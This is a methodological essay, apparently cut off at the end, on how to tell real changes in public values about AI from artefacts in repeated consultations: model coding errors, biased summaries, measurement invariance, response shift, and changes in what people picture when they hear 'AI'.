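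The best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%, counting both false differences and missed ones. These models were of the GPT-4o generation, and current models are much more capable, so the rate may well be lower now. But more accurate coding didn't reliably prevent wrong conclusions. On several tasks where the models scored above 0.93 out of 1 for accuracy, more than half the conclusions were wrong. Errors were most common for results close to the threshold of statistical significance, where many shifts between rounds are likely to fall.

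Prompt wording explained less than 1% of the predictable variation in these errors. But for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. An organiser who tries several combinations on the second round and keeps the most interesting result could find a shift on almost any question, even if opinions hadn't changed. It is safer to choose the model and prompt before seeing the new replies.

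Baumann and colleagues got false positives about 10% of the time when they used 100 human labels and no model labels, compared with 30–40% when they combined human and model labels without correction. More elaborate statistical corrections also reduced false positives, but with them the share of real differences that the tests missed rose by up to 60 percentage points.

### Views that drop out of the summary

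Many readers will see only a summary of the replies, and summaries can distort a trend even when the counts are right. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 1,000 written opinions about tariffs and 1,000 about how AI had changed people's lives. Participants who thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans were represented less well in the summaries than other participants were. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 between randomly chosen groups.

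The researchers also used software to pick out unusual opinions and found a similar gap, although fewer than 10% of the people in the two minority groups were in both. The scores came from another model that the researchers had trained on people's ratings. Its scores correlated with those ratings at only about 0.48, so the direction of the gap is more trustworthy than its exact size.

The order of the replies could affect a summary if, for example, a model takes its themes from the first batch and forces later replies into them. The study found no meaningful effect of order, so order is probably a smaller risk than a change of model.

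Suppose a view falls from 12% of replies to 9%, which could easily happen by chance. If the model includes it in the first summary but not the second, readers may think it has vanished. Publishing the count for every theme next to the summary would prevent this.

Models may also favour certain kinds of argument. *DOCKET* (2026) compared comments on proposed US regulations with comments that models generated. Procedural points made up 60% of the models' claims and 16% of people's, while personal experience almost disappeared from the models' versions. The researchers expect summaries to show the same pattern. That is plausible, but a model has less freedom when summarising existing replies than when inventing new ones.

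### People are inconsistent too

Human coding varies over time because coders get tired, change their minds about what a theme includes, and leave between rounds. In the study of food-benefit comments, a human annotator labelled 40 comments, then revised the labels on 21 of them after seeing the models' labels. Some of these revisions were probably improvements, but if the annotator had made them between two rounds, they would have looked like a change in the public's views.

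When the Incubator for AI tested Consult on a UK consultation about disability benefits, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. The tool's choice of themes matched the reviewers' more closely than the reviewers matched one another. The Incubator built the tool and so has an interest in the result, but the comparison is fair. A single model with a saved prompt may well be more consistent than 125 people.

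The UK government's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that, in a Scottish test, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses, and their corrections had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes. This is good evidence that Consult can identify the most common concerns, but weaker evidence about trends, because a theme can lose five percentage points and keep its rank. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* gives a median review time of 23 seconds, so some reviewers may have accepted themes they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

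Models also cost less. Early tests suggested that Consult would be 400 times cheaper than existing methods. Without a model, a small organisation with 50,000 replies may leave most of them unread.

### Running the old replies again

The most useful safeguard is to keep the original replies and rerun every earlier round with the current model, prompt and theme list. In the invented consultation, the replacement model would assign the theme to 25.4% of replies in both rounds, so the false fall would disappear without any human coding. This requires the untranslated text, including replies that the first model discarded. Hitzig and colleagues released the fuller version of their data partly so that others could try different ways of condensing it, but they had already removed the criteria that failed their first screening.

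Consultations could also record the model, prompt and policy version with each result, as Dobi and colleagues do in Pinterest's system. They use fixed model versions where they can. When a figure jumps, they label the same items again and have experts check the ones that influenced the figure most. If the labelling was at fault, they correct the earlier figures too.

A consultation should also keep a few hundred replies that people have coded carefully, and test each new model on them before using it. If people recode some of these replies each round without seeing the old codes, the consultation can check whether human coding standards have changed. This fixed set can't show how a model handles new kinds of reply, so it doesn't replace the fresh sample that the correction formula needs.

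Running three or four models on both rounds and publishing all the results would show how much the measured shift depends on the choice of model. If a theme falls by five points under one model and stays level under the others, the organisers shouldn't report a fall. If it falls under all of them, the evidence for a fall is better, although models trained on similar text may share the same errors.

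Participants can also check the results, a step that OpenAI skipped for its final proposals. An organiser could show a few hundred participants the theme that the model assigned to their reply and ask whether it fits. Some people will agree with anything, so a random half should instead see a theme that the model didn't assign to their reply. If these participants accept their theme nearly as often as the others accept theirs, acceptance is weak evidence that the model's themes fit the replies.

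## Does a set of questions measure the same value in every round?

Even if the wording, platform and sample stay the same, people may start to understand or use a question differently. Organisers can't detect this from a single percentage, but they often can by asking several questions about the same value and checking whether the answers are still correlated.

Several questions also measure the value better than one, because what their answers have in common depends less on issues specific to any one question. Whether people agree that an AI system should help with a legal request it thinks is bad for the user depends on how much they care about freedom of choice, but also on what they think the law allows. A statement about giving frank health information also raises freedom of choice, but not the question of what is legal.

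### A model of an answer

Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, describe the standard model, which treats the value as a hidden quantity that influences every answer:

**answer = intercept + loading × underlying value + error**

The intercept is the answer we expect from someone whose underlying value is zero on whatever scale we use for it. The loading is how much the answer rises when the value rises by one unit. Errors average out to zero across many people, which leaves:

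**average answer = intercept + loading × average value**

The average answer can rise because people's values have changed or because the intercept has. We can't tell which from one statement, but with three we can check whether the average answers all moved in proportion to their loadings, as they should if the value changed.

In the example below, 1,000 people in each round rate three statements from 1 to 7, and the loadings stay the same.

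| An AI system should… | Loading | First round | Second round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a legal request it thinks is bad for the user | 1.0 | 4.2 | 4.8 | +0.6 |
| Give adults frank information about a dangerous hobby | 0.8 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Let adults take risks with their own savings | 1.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Average of the three | 1.0 | 4.3 | 4.5 | +0.2 |

If people's three-item averages have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 0.2-point rise has a z-score of 3.0, but a change in the first statement's intercept explains it better than a change in values. A real rise of 0.2 in the underlying value would have raised the three statements by 0.20, 0.16 and 0.24 points. An organiser who looked only at the bottom row would miss this and report that people had come to care more about freedom. The intercept could have changed if, for example, the government had banned the most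 ruinous forms of online gambling between rounds. "A legal request" would then make people think of milder cases, and people with the same values would agree more readily.

The averages would fit equally well if the underlying value had risen by 0.6 while the intercepts of the other two statements had fallen by 0.48 and 0.72. This seems less likely because both intercepts would have to fall by just the right amounts, but the averages alone can't rule it out. Outside evidence, such as the gambling ban, makes the organiser's case much stronger.

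### Three tests in order

A set of questions has measurement invariance if it relates to the underlying value in the same way in every round. Researchers usually test for this with multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, which fits a model to all the rounds together and adds a requirement at each step.

| Level | What must be the same in each round | What organisers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
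| Configural | Which questions reflect which value | Nothing yet |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the value relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The average value |

A trend in the average value needs scalar invariance. The three statements above would pass the metric test and fail the scalar one.

Each requirement tends to worsen the model's fit to the data, so researchers must decide how much loss of fit to accept. A chi-square test often rejects a model over trivial differences when the sample is large. Many researchers instead use the comparative fit index (CFI), which normally runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much better the model fits than one in which the questions are unrelated. By convention, a requirement is accepted if adding it lowers the CFI by no more than about 0.01.

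Because the CFI describes the whole model, it can hide a problem in one part. *Psychometric validation of the Turkish Brief General AI Self-Efficacy Scale* (2026) compared people who knew little about AI with people who knew more. Requiring equal loadings lowered the CFI by only 0.009, yet the loadings were much lower in the less knowledgeable group, and some were negative. Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, objects that researchers test the first, configural model too leniently, so the later steps may build on a wrong model. Some published tests also contain mistakes. *Degrees of Freedom in Multigroup Confirmatory Factor Analyses* checked 128 studies and found that in about a quarter of the articles, at least one reported figure didn't match the model described.

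### When a test fails

Survey questions rarely pass all three tests exactly. One remedy is partial invariance, which lets the intercepts or loadings of some questions differ between rounds and estimates the change from the rest. Leitgöb and colleagues report a common rule that two questions are enough if their loadings and intercepts stay the same between rounds. Some simulations have found that two are too few, but a detailed one from 2019 found two sufficient under various conditions. In the example, letting the first statement's intercept differ and using the other two to estimate the change gives a change of zero.

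Approximate invariance allows some differences between rounds. In the Bayesian version, researchers assume that these differences are small, for instance that they follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of 0.01, so that about 95% of them are within 0.2 of zero. This suits a scale with many tiny differences that cancel out, but in the example it would pull the one large change towards zero and distort the other estimates. The alignment method assumes that most questions behave the same way and a few behave very differently, which is closer to the example. With only three or four questions, the organiser has little evidence for choosing between these assumptions, and the choice can determine the result.

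### Recalibrating and redefining

In 1976 Robert Golembiewski and colleagues, who studied change in organisations, distinguished three ways answers can shift. Alpha change is a real change, measured on a constant scale. In beta change, people recalibrate the scale, so a 5 no longer means what it used to. In gamma change, they redefine the concept. For example, people who once thought a chatbot user's freedom meant getting an answer to any question might now think it means not being manipulated. Survey statements about refusals would then leave out much of what they care about.

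Health researchers later took up the problem, partly because some patients with life-threatening diseases report a stable or improving quality of life. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. After an attack of renal colic, the person rates the same back pain at 3.

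George Howard and colleagues introduced the term "response shift" in a 1979 study of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet said in interviews that the programme had helped. Howard and colleagues suggested that participants now judged themselves by a different standard. To check for this, they proposed the then-test, in which people rate their earlier state again after giving their second answer. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of a patient who rated his pain at 8 before treatment and 5 afterwards. He then decided that the first rating should have been 6, which reduced his improvement from three points to one.

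The then-test depends on memory, and people who can't remember their past state tend to infer it from their present state and their beliefs about how they have changed. This makes the test a poor check for a consultation held once a year.

Health researchers also look for reprioritisation, a change in how much each part of life counts towards a person's overall quality of life. After a car crash, for example, relationships may come to matter more than physical abilities. This makes it harder for researchers to tell whether a treatment worked, but it may be what the organisers of a consultation on AI norms want to find. If people's overall opinion of a chatbot comes to depend more on whether it respects their choices and less on whether it protects them, they may be giving freedom more weight. Researchers usually detect reprioritisation as a change in loadings, so an organiser who automatically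 corrects for changed loadings could remove a real change in values.

Frans Oort's formula, which Leitgöb and colleagues set out, separates these components for each question:

**observed change = change in intercept + change in loading × later value + change in value × earlier loading**

Suppose we use one statement as a fixed reference and estimate from it that the underlying value rose from 4.0 to 4.2. The average answer to another statement rose from 4.2 to 4.8, while its intercept rose from 1.00 to 1.23 and its loading from 0.80 to 0.85. The change in intercept contributes 0.23 points, the change in loading 0.21 (0.05 × 4.2), and the change in the value 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8). Only about a quarter of the 0.6-point rise therefore comes from the underlying value. This calculation fails if the reference statement has itself changed.

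*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies. At least one response shift was found in 87% of them, but only 16% of the 4,868 effects tested for were present. Most median estimates of recalibration were between 0.20 and 0.30 standard deviations. If opinions are normally distributed, a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations is enough to raise agreement from 54% to 60%, so recalibration as large as those medians could easily account for the rise in the invented example. Recalibration would probably be smaller in a consultation, since few people's experience of chatbots changes them as much as a serious illness. The medians may also be too high, because they come from effects whose size Sawatzky and colleagues could determine, and 48% of those were response shifts, compared with 16% of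 all the effects tested for.

### Anchoring vignettes

An anchoring vignette is a short description that people rate in every round. Sawatzky and colleagues describe studies in which patients rated a hypothetical health state at different times. The description stays the same, so a change in its average rating suggests people are using the scale differently.

For example, an organiser could ask people how much freedom chatbots should give their users, from 1 to 7. People would also rate, on the same scale, how much freedom a chatbot gives if it warns a user once about a risky investment and then helps. Suppose that in the next round the average answer to the first question rises from 4.5 to 5.0, and the average rating of that chatbot rises from 4.0 to 4.5. The gap is still half a point, so people probably want about as much freedom as before and are using higher numbers to say so.

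A vignette question works only if people picture the same chatbot in both rounds and use the scale the same way for that question and the one it is paired with. It should ask how much freedom the chatbot gives, not whether that amount is right, because a change in approval could be a change in values.

### What the tests have found over time

Questions about basic human values have measured the same values fairly consistently over time. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) used 11 years of data from 10,860 people who rated guiding principles such as "equality" and "obedient". The four scales with at least three items (universalism, benevolence, conformity and achievement) had equal loadings and intercepts across the years. The researchers didn't test the scales for stimulation, self-direction and hedonism, because these had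 only one or two items each.

Scalar invariance also held in the two-round study *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, although the researchers had to let one item's loading vary. That item, about having a good time and spoiling oneself, may well have meant something different during a pandemic.

Comparisons between countries are harder. According to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, earlier studies of the European Social Survey's value questions established metric but not scalar invariance across countries. *Conditional Values* (2026), which compares attitudes to AI in 24 countries, acknowledges that its checks don't establish that the questions work the same way in every language. A global consultation may therefore be able to compare the changes within each country more reliably than the countries'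 averages. Leitgöb and colleagues suggest testing invariance over time separately in each country for this purpose.

The evidence is weaker for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In a study of 1,496 Dutch students, *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* found that a 20-item version of the questionnaire didn't separate the five foundations well. For instance, answers about purity and fairness were very highly correlated. This problem arises at the configural step, before any comparison between rounds. *The Advent of the COVID-19 Epidemic Did Not Affect Americans' Endorsement* reports stable answers to a moral foundations questionnaire from people who took it before and after the pandemic began, but a change in intercepts could have hidden a change in the value.

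Some researchers do act on a failed test. Scalar invariance failed in *The Longitudinal Relationship Between Intrinsic Motivation, Grade Motivation and Prosocial Behavior* (2026), a two-round study of Chinese adolescents, so the researchers declined to interpret the difference in averages as development and studied only how the traits were related.

Few AI attitude scales have gone through these tests over several rounds. *Talk2AI* (2026) tested a scale of trust in language models on 770 people in four rounds. The scale passed the scalar test with a CFI change of 0.010, the usual limit. But the configural model already fitted poorly on another measure, with an RMSEA of 0.110, where researchers often want less than 0.08. The researchers attribute this to the model's complexity, but Hayduk's objection is about this kind of poor fit.

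Other studies have compared people with different experience of AI at a single time. In *Validating the AIM–N* (2026), a motivation scale for students failed the scalar test across five levels of AI use, with a CFI change of 0.018. Students who never used AI gave low ratings to "I feel more in control when using AI", probably because they had no experience to draw on. If many of them started using AI before the next round, the average could rise even if nobody's motivation had changed. More exposure doesn't always cause this problem. *Measuring Positive and Negative Attitudes Associated With the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a Chinese version of a scale for nurses had scalar invariance between people who were and weren't aware of AI in healthcare.

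Researchers often can't run the tests because the surveys didn't repeat enough questions. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026) looked for nine AI-related concepts in four Pew Research Center surveys from 2021 to 2024. Only two of the nine appeared in three of the surveys, too few for a formal model of change.

### Is the problem overstated?

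Some researchers don't accept that a failed test rules out a comparison. Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart used an index of "self-expression values" to compare cultures. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev (2016) reports trying to test the index for invariance and finding so much non-invariance that the models didn't converge. Welzel responds in Rudnev's *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016) that the tests put too much weight on whether the answers to a set of questions correlate with each other. He argues that they lead researchers to throw out indices with powerful "external linkages", meaning indices that are strongly related to the things theory says they should be.

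Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) add in *Non-invariance?* that when a country's average is close to one end of a rating scale, answers have little room to vary. This shrinks the correlations between questions, so the loadings can differ from those in other countries even if everyone understands the questions in the same way.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that factor models for ordered answer categories can deal with the ends of the scale. They also dispute Welzel and colleagues' view that value indices are formative, meaning that the questions define the concept instead of reflecting a hidden cause. A price index is formative, since bread and petrol both belong in it even if their prices move separately. Meuleman and colleagues find too little theoretical support for treating values this way, and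 add that checking an index against external linkages already assumes that its scores are comparable. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, agree that researchers can apply the tests too narrowly, but argue that an index can show the expected external linkages and still be biased. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, maintain that non-invariance is an artifact of different averages on closed scales, and offer a mathematical proof.

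For trends, Meuleman and colleagues have the better argument. If a new law adds 0.6 points to everyone's answer to a statement, that statement's correlations with age, politics and everything else stay the same. External linkages therefore can't reveal a change in the intercept, the change most likely to create a false trend. Welzel's argument about the ends of the scale also matters less when comparing the same country a year apart, because the averages are usually similar. It could still matter for a statement that nearly everyone supports.

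Welzel and colleagues are right that a failed test doesn't make the data worthless. A formative index suits some consultations, such as those measuring how permissive people want chatbots to be across medicine, money and politics. Opinions on these topics could change independently even if nothing is wrong with the questions. Publishing the result for every statement next to the average would let readers see whether a single statement caused a shift in the average.

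### Shifts that move every answer

These methods need several questions about each value. With only three questions per value and separate samples, a model with one underlying value always fits perfectly, so the configural step can't fail. Four or five questions per value would be better, but a consultation with 60 statements would then cover only 12 to 15 values.

Even with a long scale, researchers can't distinguish a real change in the value from a shift in the questions' intercepts that is proportional to their loadings. If the three intercepts in the example had risen by 0.20, 0.16 and 0.24 points, the averages would have been the same as after a real rise of 0.2 in the underlying value. A new platform that makes people more inclined to agree could have roughly this effect.

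*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) may contain an example. Over more than a year, 114 people's average positive attitude to AI fell from 3.84 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and their average negative attitude fell from 3.45 to 3.17. Their feelings about AI may have weakened, as the study suggests, but they may also have become less willing to agree with statements of any kind. Testing each scale separately might not reveal that second change.

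Smallenbroek and Stanciu removed this kind of drift by subtracting each person's average rating across all the values. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) did the same in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, which followed 1,599 people in the same Dutch panel for 12 years and found that values changed mainly among Millennials. The adjusted scores show only relative importance, so they wouldn't change if people came to care more about every value by the same amount. That is acceptable for a consultation on AI norms, where the main question is which consideration should give way.

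A consultation can get a similar benefit by including some statements that favour protecting users and others that favour their freedom. If people became more inclined to agree with any statement, agreement with both sets would rise, whereas a real change in priorities should raise one and lower the other. However, a loss of confidence in AI systems' judgement would also produce that second pattern, because people would want more freedom from advice they no longer trusted. Organisers therefore have to ask people what they believe about the systems to distinguish a loss of confidence from a change in values.

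## What if "AI" no longer means the same technology?

A person who was asked in 2022 how an AI system should behave might have pictured a film robot, or the software that recommends products on a shopping site. In 2024 the same person might have pictured a chatbot, and in 2026 an agent that books flights and spends money on its own. An organiser who used the same wording each time would have been asking about three different things.

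A word's referent is the thing people take it to mean. When the referent of "AI" changes, people may value freedom as much as before but apply that value to a different technology. This differs from gamma change, in which people redefine the value itself.

Suppose that some people in the invented consultation picture a chatbot that only gives advice, and 66% of them agree that an AI system should help with a legal request it thinks is bad for the user. The rest picture a machine that carries out the request itself, and only 46% of them agree. If 40% picture a chatbot in the first round and 70% do in the second, agreement will rise from 54% to 60%, although neither picture has become more or less acceptable:

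**referent effect = change in the share who picture a technology × gap in agreement between technologies**

Here that is 0.30 × 20, or 6 points. If people then start to think of agents instead of chatbots when they hear "AI", agreement could fall back in the third round.

### What people have in mind

Some people have long associated AI with robots. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an earlier survey in which about half of respondents could give a plausible definition of AI and 25% associated it mainly with robots. In August 2023, YouGov asked Americans which of ten technologies they thought of first when they thought of AI. Robotic automation was the most common choice (20%), ahead of text-generation tools (13%) and customer support chatbots (10%). People aged 45 and over were more likely to think of robots, while younger adults were more likely to think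 of text generators.

By February 2026, about three in ten US adults named chatbots first and 8% named robots or science fiction, according to *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). But respondents answered in their own words rather than choosing from a list. Chatbots were already among the most common answers when YouGov asked an open question in 2023, so the real change may be smaller than the two surveys suggest.

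A study that asked the same question throughout gives better evidence of change. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like…" in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. Comparisons with a computer or a search engine became less common, and those with a teacher, a friend or an assistant became more common. The researchers used a language model to score how human-like each metaphor made AI seem, and found a 34% increase over the period. People's metaphors for AI are probably related to which technology they have in mind, though they don't show it directly. The metaphors also predicted attitudes. For example, people who compared AI to a thief tended to trust it less.

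Many people don't recognise the AI they already use. In another YouGov poll from August 2023, 76% identified a chatbot that answers customers' questions as AI, but only 46% identified a fitness tracker that analyses sleep and exercise. When an organiser asks about "products that use AI", each person therefore answers about the products they recognise as AI, and that list can grow between rounds even if the products stay the same.

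### Different uses, different answers

A change in what people take "AI" to mean can shift survey answers because people judge its uses differently. Stanford HAI reports a 2024 survey in which 44% of US adults expected AI to have a positive impact on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 23% for how people do their jobs and 9% for elections. If news about deepfakes led more people to think of elections and fewer to think of hospitals, optimism about "AI" could fall sharply even if people's expectations for each area stayed the same.

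Asking about specific uses of AI removes part of this problem. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), Baumann, Urman and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and a similar number in mid-2023. They asked about seven specific decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or release a prisoner. They began both rounds with the same definition of AI as software that learns from data, and told people to disregard film machines such as HAL 9000.

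Averaged over the seven decisions, the share calling AI "not acceptable at all" still rose from 24% to 30%, and the share who wanted only humans to decide rose from 18% to 26%. This rise can't be the result of people thinking of loans in one round and prisons in the next, but they may have pictured a different kind of AI making the loan decision. ChatGPT didn't exist in the first round, and by the second, 96% had heard of it and 45% had tried it. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that people's idea of AI may have changed and that they can't be sure everyone adopted the definition.

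### Why did nervousness jump and then stop?

The Ipsos AI Monitor shows a similar change on a larger scale. The table gives the share of people who agreed with each of four statements, averaged across the participating countries.

| Statement | Late 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products and services using AI make me nervous | 39% | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| They will profoundly change my daily life in the next 3–5 years | 60% | 66% | 66% | 67% |
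| They have more benefits than drawbacks | 52% | 54% | 55% | 59% |
| I know which types of products and services use AI | 50% | 51% | 52% | 53% |

Stanford HAI dates the first survey to 2022, the year Ipsos published it. Nervousness rose by 13 points over about 18 months that included the launch of ChatGPT, and has barely changed since. Changes in the list of countries explain little of the rise. In the 25 countries surveyed both times, average nervousness rose from 40% to 51%, and it increased in every country.

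The question's wording may have changed too. Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defined AI in the question as "computers and robots doing things that traditionally require using human intelligence", while Ipsos' *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023) prints the question without a definition. If Ipsos did drop the definition, people were freer to think of whatever was in the news. But a mention of robots seems more likely to worry people than to calm them, and Pew found a similar jump between 2022 and 2023 on its question about concern and excitement, whose wording did not change. A greater tendency to agree with any statement is also a poor explanation, because agreement with two of the other statements rose by only one or two points.

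The remaining explanations are much harder to separate. People may have started thinking of chatbots instead of shopping recommendations when they hear "AI". They may have become more worried about the same products after reading about failures, which would be a change in beliefs about risk. Or they may have come to care more about something that AI threatens, such as privacy.

The levelling off fits the first explanation well, since people can only discover chatbots once, but it also fits a single burst of alarming news with a lasting effect. The small rise in the share who know which products use AI doesn't show which explanation is right, because people can start picturing a different technology when they hear "AI" without feeling better informed. Knowing what people had in mind in late 2021 would help most, but it is too late to ask them.

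The flat line since 2023 may hide a change in attitudes. AI systems became far more capable between 2023 and 2025, so people who were equally nervous in both years may have become more relaxed about any given level of capability. Stable answers are evidence of stable attitudes only if people have the same technology in mind each time.

A new name could also change what people picture. If a survey replaced "AI" with "superintelligence", respondents might picture something more powerful, because researchers generally use that word for systems that far surpass people. The Swiss survey told respondents to ignore such systems. Even surveys that kept "AI" could be affected if the public came to treat the two words as synonyms. Organisers could measure the effect with a split ballot, ideally before the new name became familiar.

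### Older questions about moving targets

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which analysed New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016, already described attitudes to AI as hard to study over time because the term has no precise definition.

Marist Poll cites two surveys as signs of growing concern about automation. In 1965, 8% of Americans felt threatened by automation at work. In 2008, 16% of full-time workers who used a computer at work had heard of jobs at their workplace being replaced by computers or automation. But the 2008 question was about events, not feelings, and by then "automation" covered office software that hardly anyone could have pictured in 1965.

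In other long-running questions, the referent stays the same but the baseline moves. Since the 1970s the General Social Survey has asked whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on problems such as crime and education. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien pointed out in 1995 that people answer such questions relative to what the government already spends, much as a thermostat responds to the temperature of a room:

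**relative preference = preferred level − current level**

If spending rises to the level people want, fewer of them will say "too little", even though they want the same amount as before. Many questions about AI have this form, including whether the government has done too little to regulate it and whether it is developing too fast.

A consultation could easily make the same mistake with model behaviour. Suppose people want chatbots to have a caution level of 5 out of 10 and think current ones are at 7. Most will say that chatbots are too cautious. If the developer then lowers the level to 5, the complaint will largely disappear in the next round, and an organiser might conclude that the public has become more protective. To avoid this, the organiser can ask how cautious people want chatbots to be and, separately, how cautious they think chatbots are now. People may be wrong about the second,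 but comparing both answers across rounds shows whether their preferences or their perceptions have changed.

### Four ways to pin down the object

The most direct remedy is to specify what people are judging with a capability vignette, a short description of what the system can do. The anchoring vignettes described earlier instead check whether people use a rating scale in the same way. A capability vignette might read: "A chatbot can search the web and write text, but it can't spend money or send messages. An adult asks for help putting all their savings into one company. The chatbot thinks this is a mistake. Should it help?"

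A vignette like this goes out of date. In a few years, a chatbot that can't send a message may seem odd, and people may ignore the restriction or wonder why it is there. They will also assume that whatever the description leaves out, such as how often the chatbot is wrong, matches the systems they know. The organiser can check whether people ignored the restriction by asking them afterwards what the chatbot in the description could do. If fewer people answer correctly each round, the vignette needs replacing, and the organiser should give the old and new versions to random halves of the same sample. If the new version describes a more capable system, though, the organiser shouldn't subtract the difference in answers as a wording effect, because people may want different things from the two systems.

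Another option is to keep the general question and also ask people which technology they had in mind. This tracks changes in what people mean by "AI" and lets the organiser reweight the second round to match the first round's mix of technologies. In the invented example, weighting chatbots at 40% of answers again would bring agreement back to 54%. But people's attitudes may influence what they picture. Among the Pew respondents Gottfried and colleagues describe, 4% answered a question about which technology came to mind with a negative view of AI. People can also move between groups. If people whose agreement is 56% switch from picturing machines that act to picturing chatbots, agreement will fall in both groups even though nobody has changed their answer.

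Asking the follow-up before the main question may influence the main answer. If it comes afterwards, its answers may reflect what the main question brought to mind. Randomising the order would at least show how large this effect is.

Organisers can also tie questions to behaviours, such as "refuses" or "acts without asking", which stay meaningful as products change and are much closer to the rules developers write than questions about trust in AI are. Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that in the sixth round of its Global Dialogues, around eight in ten people preferred systems that ask permission before acting in high-stakes settings, even if that makes them slower. Still, what the behaviour means in practice depends on the system. Approving three steps of a flight booking is a small nuisance, but approving 300 steps of a longer task would defeat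 the purpose of having an agent. Support for asking permission could therefore fall because agents do longer tasks, even if people value control as much as before.

Finally, a consultation can ask general and specific questions in the same round. Suppose the organisers ask everyone the original question and randomly give half of them a vignette about a chatbot that only advises, and the other half one about an agent that carries out the request:

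| Question | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| "An AI system" | 54% | 60% |
| A chatbot that only advises | 66% | 66% |
| An agent that carries out the request | 46% | 46% |

The most likely explanation is that more people now think of chatbots when they read "an AI system". If agreement had risen by six points in all three rows, this would be a poor explanation. With 1,000 people per round, however, each vignette has only 500 answers, and the change in each has a standard error of about 3 points. The two flat rows would then be compatible with a real shift of almost six points. Also, if people start to think of AI companions and no vignette describes one, the general answer will move and the vignettes won't show why.

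None of these remedies is enough alone, but combining general questions with vignettes is probably best for a regular consultation. The general questions can pick up new technologies that the organisers did not anticipate, and the vignettes help show whether people's judgments of older technologies have changed.

### A new judgment or a new case?

Someone might want a chatbot to help with a reckless investment but want an agent to refuse to make it. Both answers can follow from one principle, such as that a helper should be more careful when its own actions would cause the harm. Most people already apply this principle to each other, and would more readily forgive a friend who explained how to buy the shares than one who used their bank password to buy them. When agents become common, this person's answer about "AI" may change because they are applying the same principle to a new case. Under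 the definition used here, which holds the meaning of the question fixed, that is not a change in values.

The distinction isn't always clear, because people don't have a complete set of principles to consult. The philosopher John Rawls argued that we revise our principles and our judgments about particular cases in light of each other. Someone who believes that adults should be free to take any lawful risk may never have considered an AI helper that could persuade a million people to take the same risk in an afternoon. Thinking about that helper could lead them to give freedom less weight in general.

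If people have reconsidered how much freedom matters, they should also answer differently about older cases, such as a chatbot that only advises and perhaps a human financial adviser. If only their answers about agents have changed, they have probably applied their existing values to the new technology. A question about a human adviser is especially useful because human advisers change slowly, although people's views of them can change for unrelated reasons.

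A developer needs both kinds of information. Rules for agents should reflect what people think of agents now, whether or not anyone's values have changed. But if agreement falls only because people have started picturing agents, a developer who tightens the rules for simple chatbots will be responding to an opinion about a different product.

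## When is a shift a change in factual beliefs and not in values?

People who care about the same things can want different rules because they expect different consequences. One person can also come to want different rules when their expectations change, even if their values stay the same.

### Chance, weight and cost

In a simple model, a person supports a restriction if:

**chance of harm × weight of the harm > cost of the restriction**

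The chance of harm is a factual belief, and the weight is how much the harm matters to the person, measured in the same units as the cost. Suppose a rule says a chatbot must refuse to help people put all their savings into one company, and someone gives the harm a weight of 10 and the lost freedom a cost of 2.

| | Believed chance | Weight | Chance × weight | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 15% | 10 | 1.5 | Opposes the rule |
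| After a change in belief | 25% | 10 | 2.5 | Supports it |
| After a change in values | 15% | 15 | 2.25 | Supports it |

A survey that asks only about the rule can't tell the last two rows apart.

This person's switching point is the cost divided by the weight, which is 20% in the first two rows. Their answer changes only when their estimate of the chance crosses that point. If few people are near their switching points, alarming news can change most people's beliefs but hardly affect support for a rule. Some people have no switching point, because they think a machine should never overrule an adult, whatever the risk.

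The distinction matters because evidence can show that a belief is wrong. Suppose people support the rule because they think 25% of these investors will be ruined, and the true figure is 5%. If they give that harm a weight of 10, the expected harm is only 0.5, so by their own standards they should oppose the rule. The developer should publish the figure and ask again before restricting anything. If they give the harm a weight of 50, they should support the rule even at 5%. Developers benefit from finding that objections to their products rest on mistakes, so the evidence should preferably come from someone else.

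### Comparing people with the same beliefs

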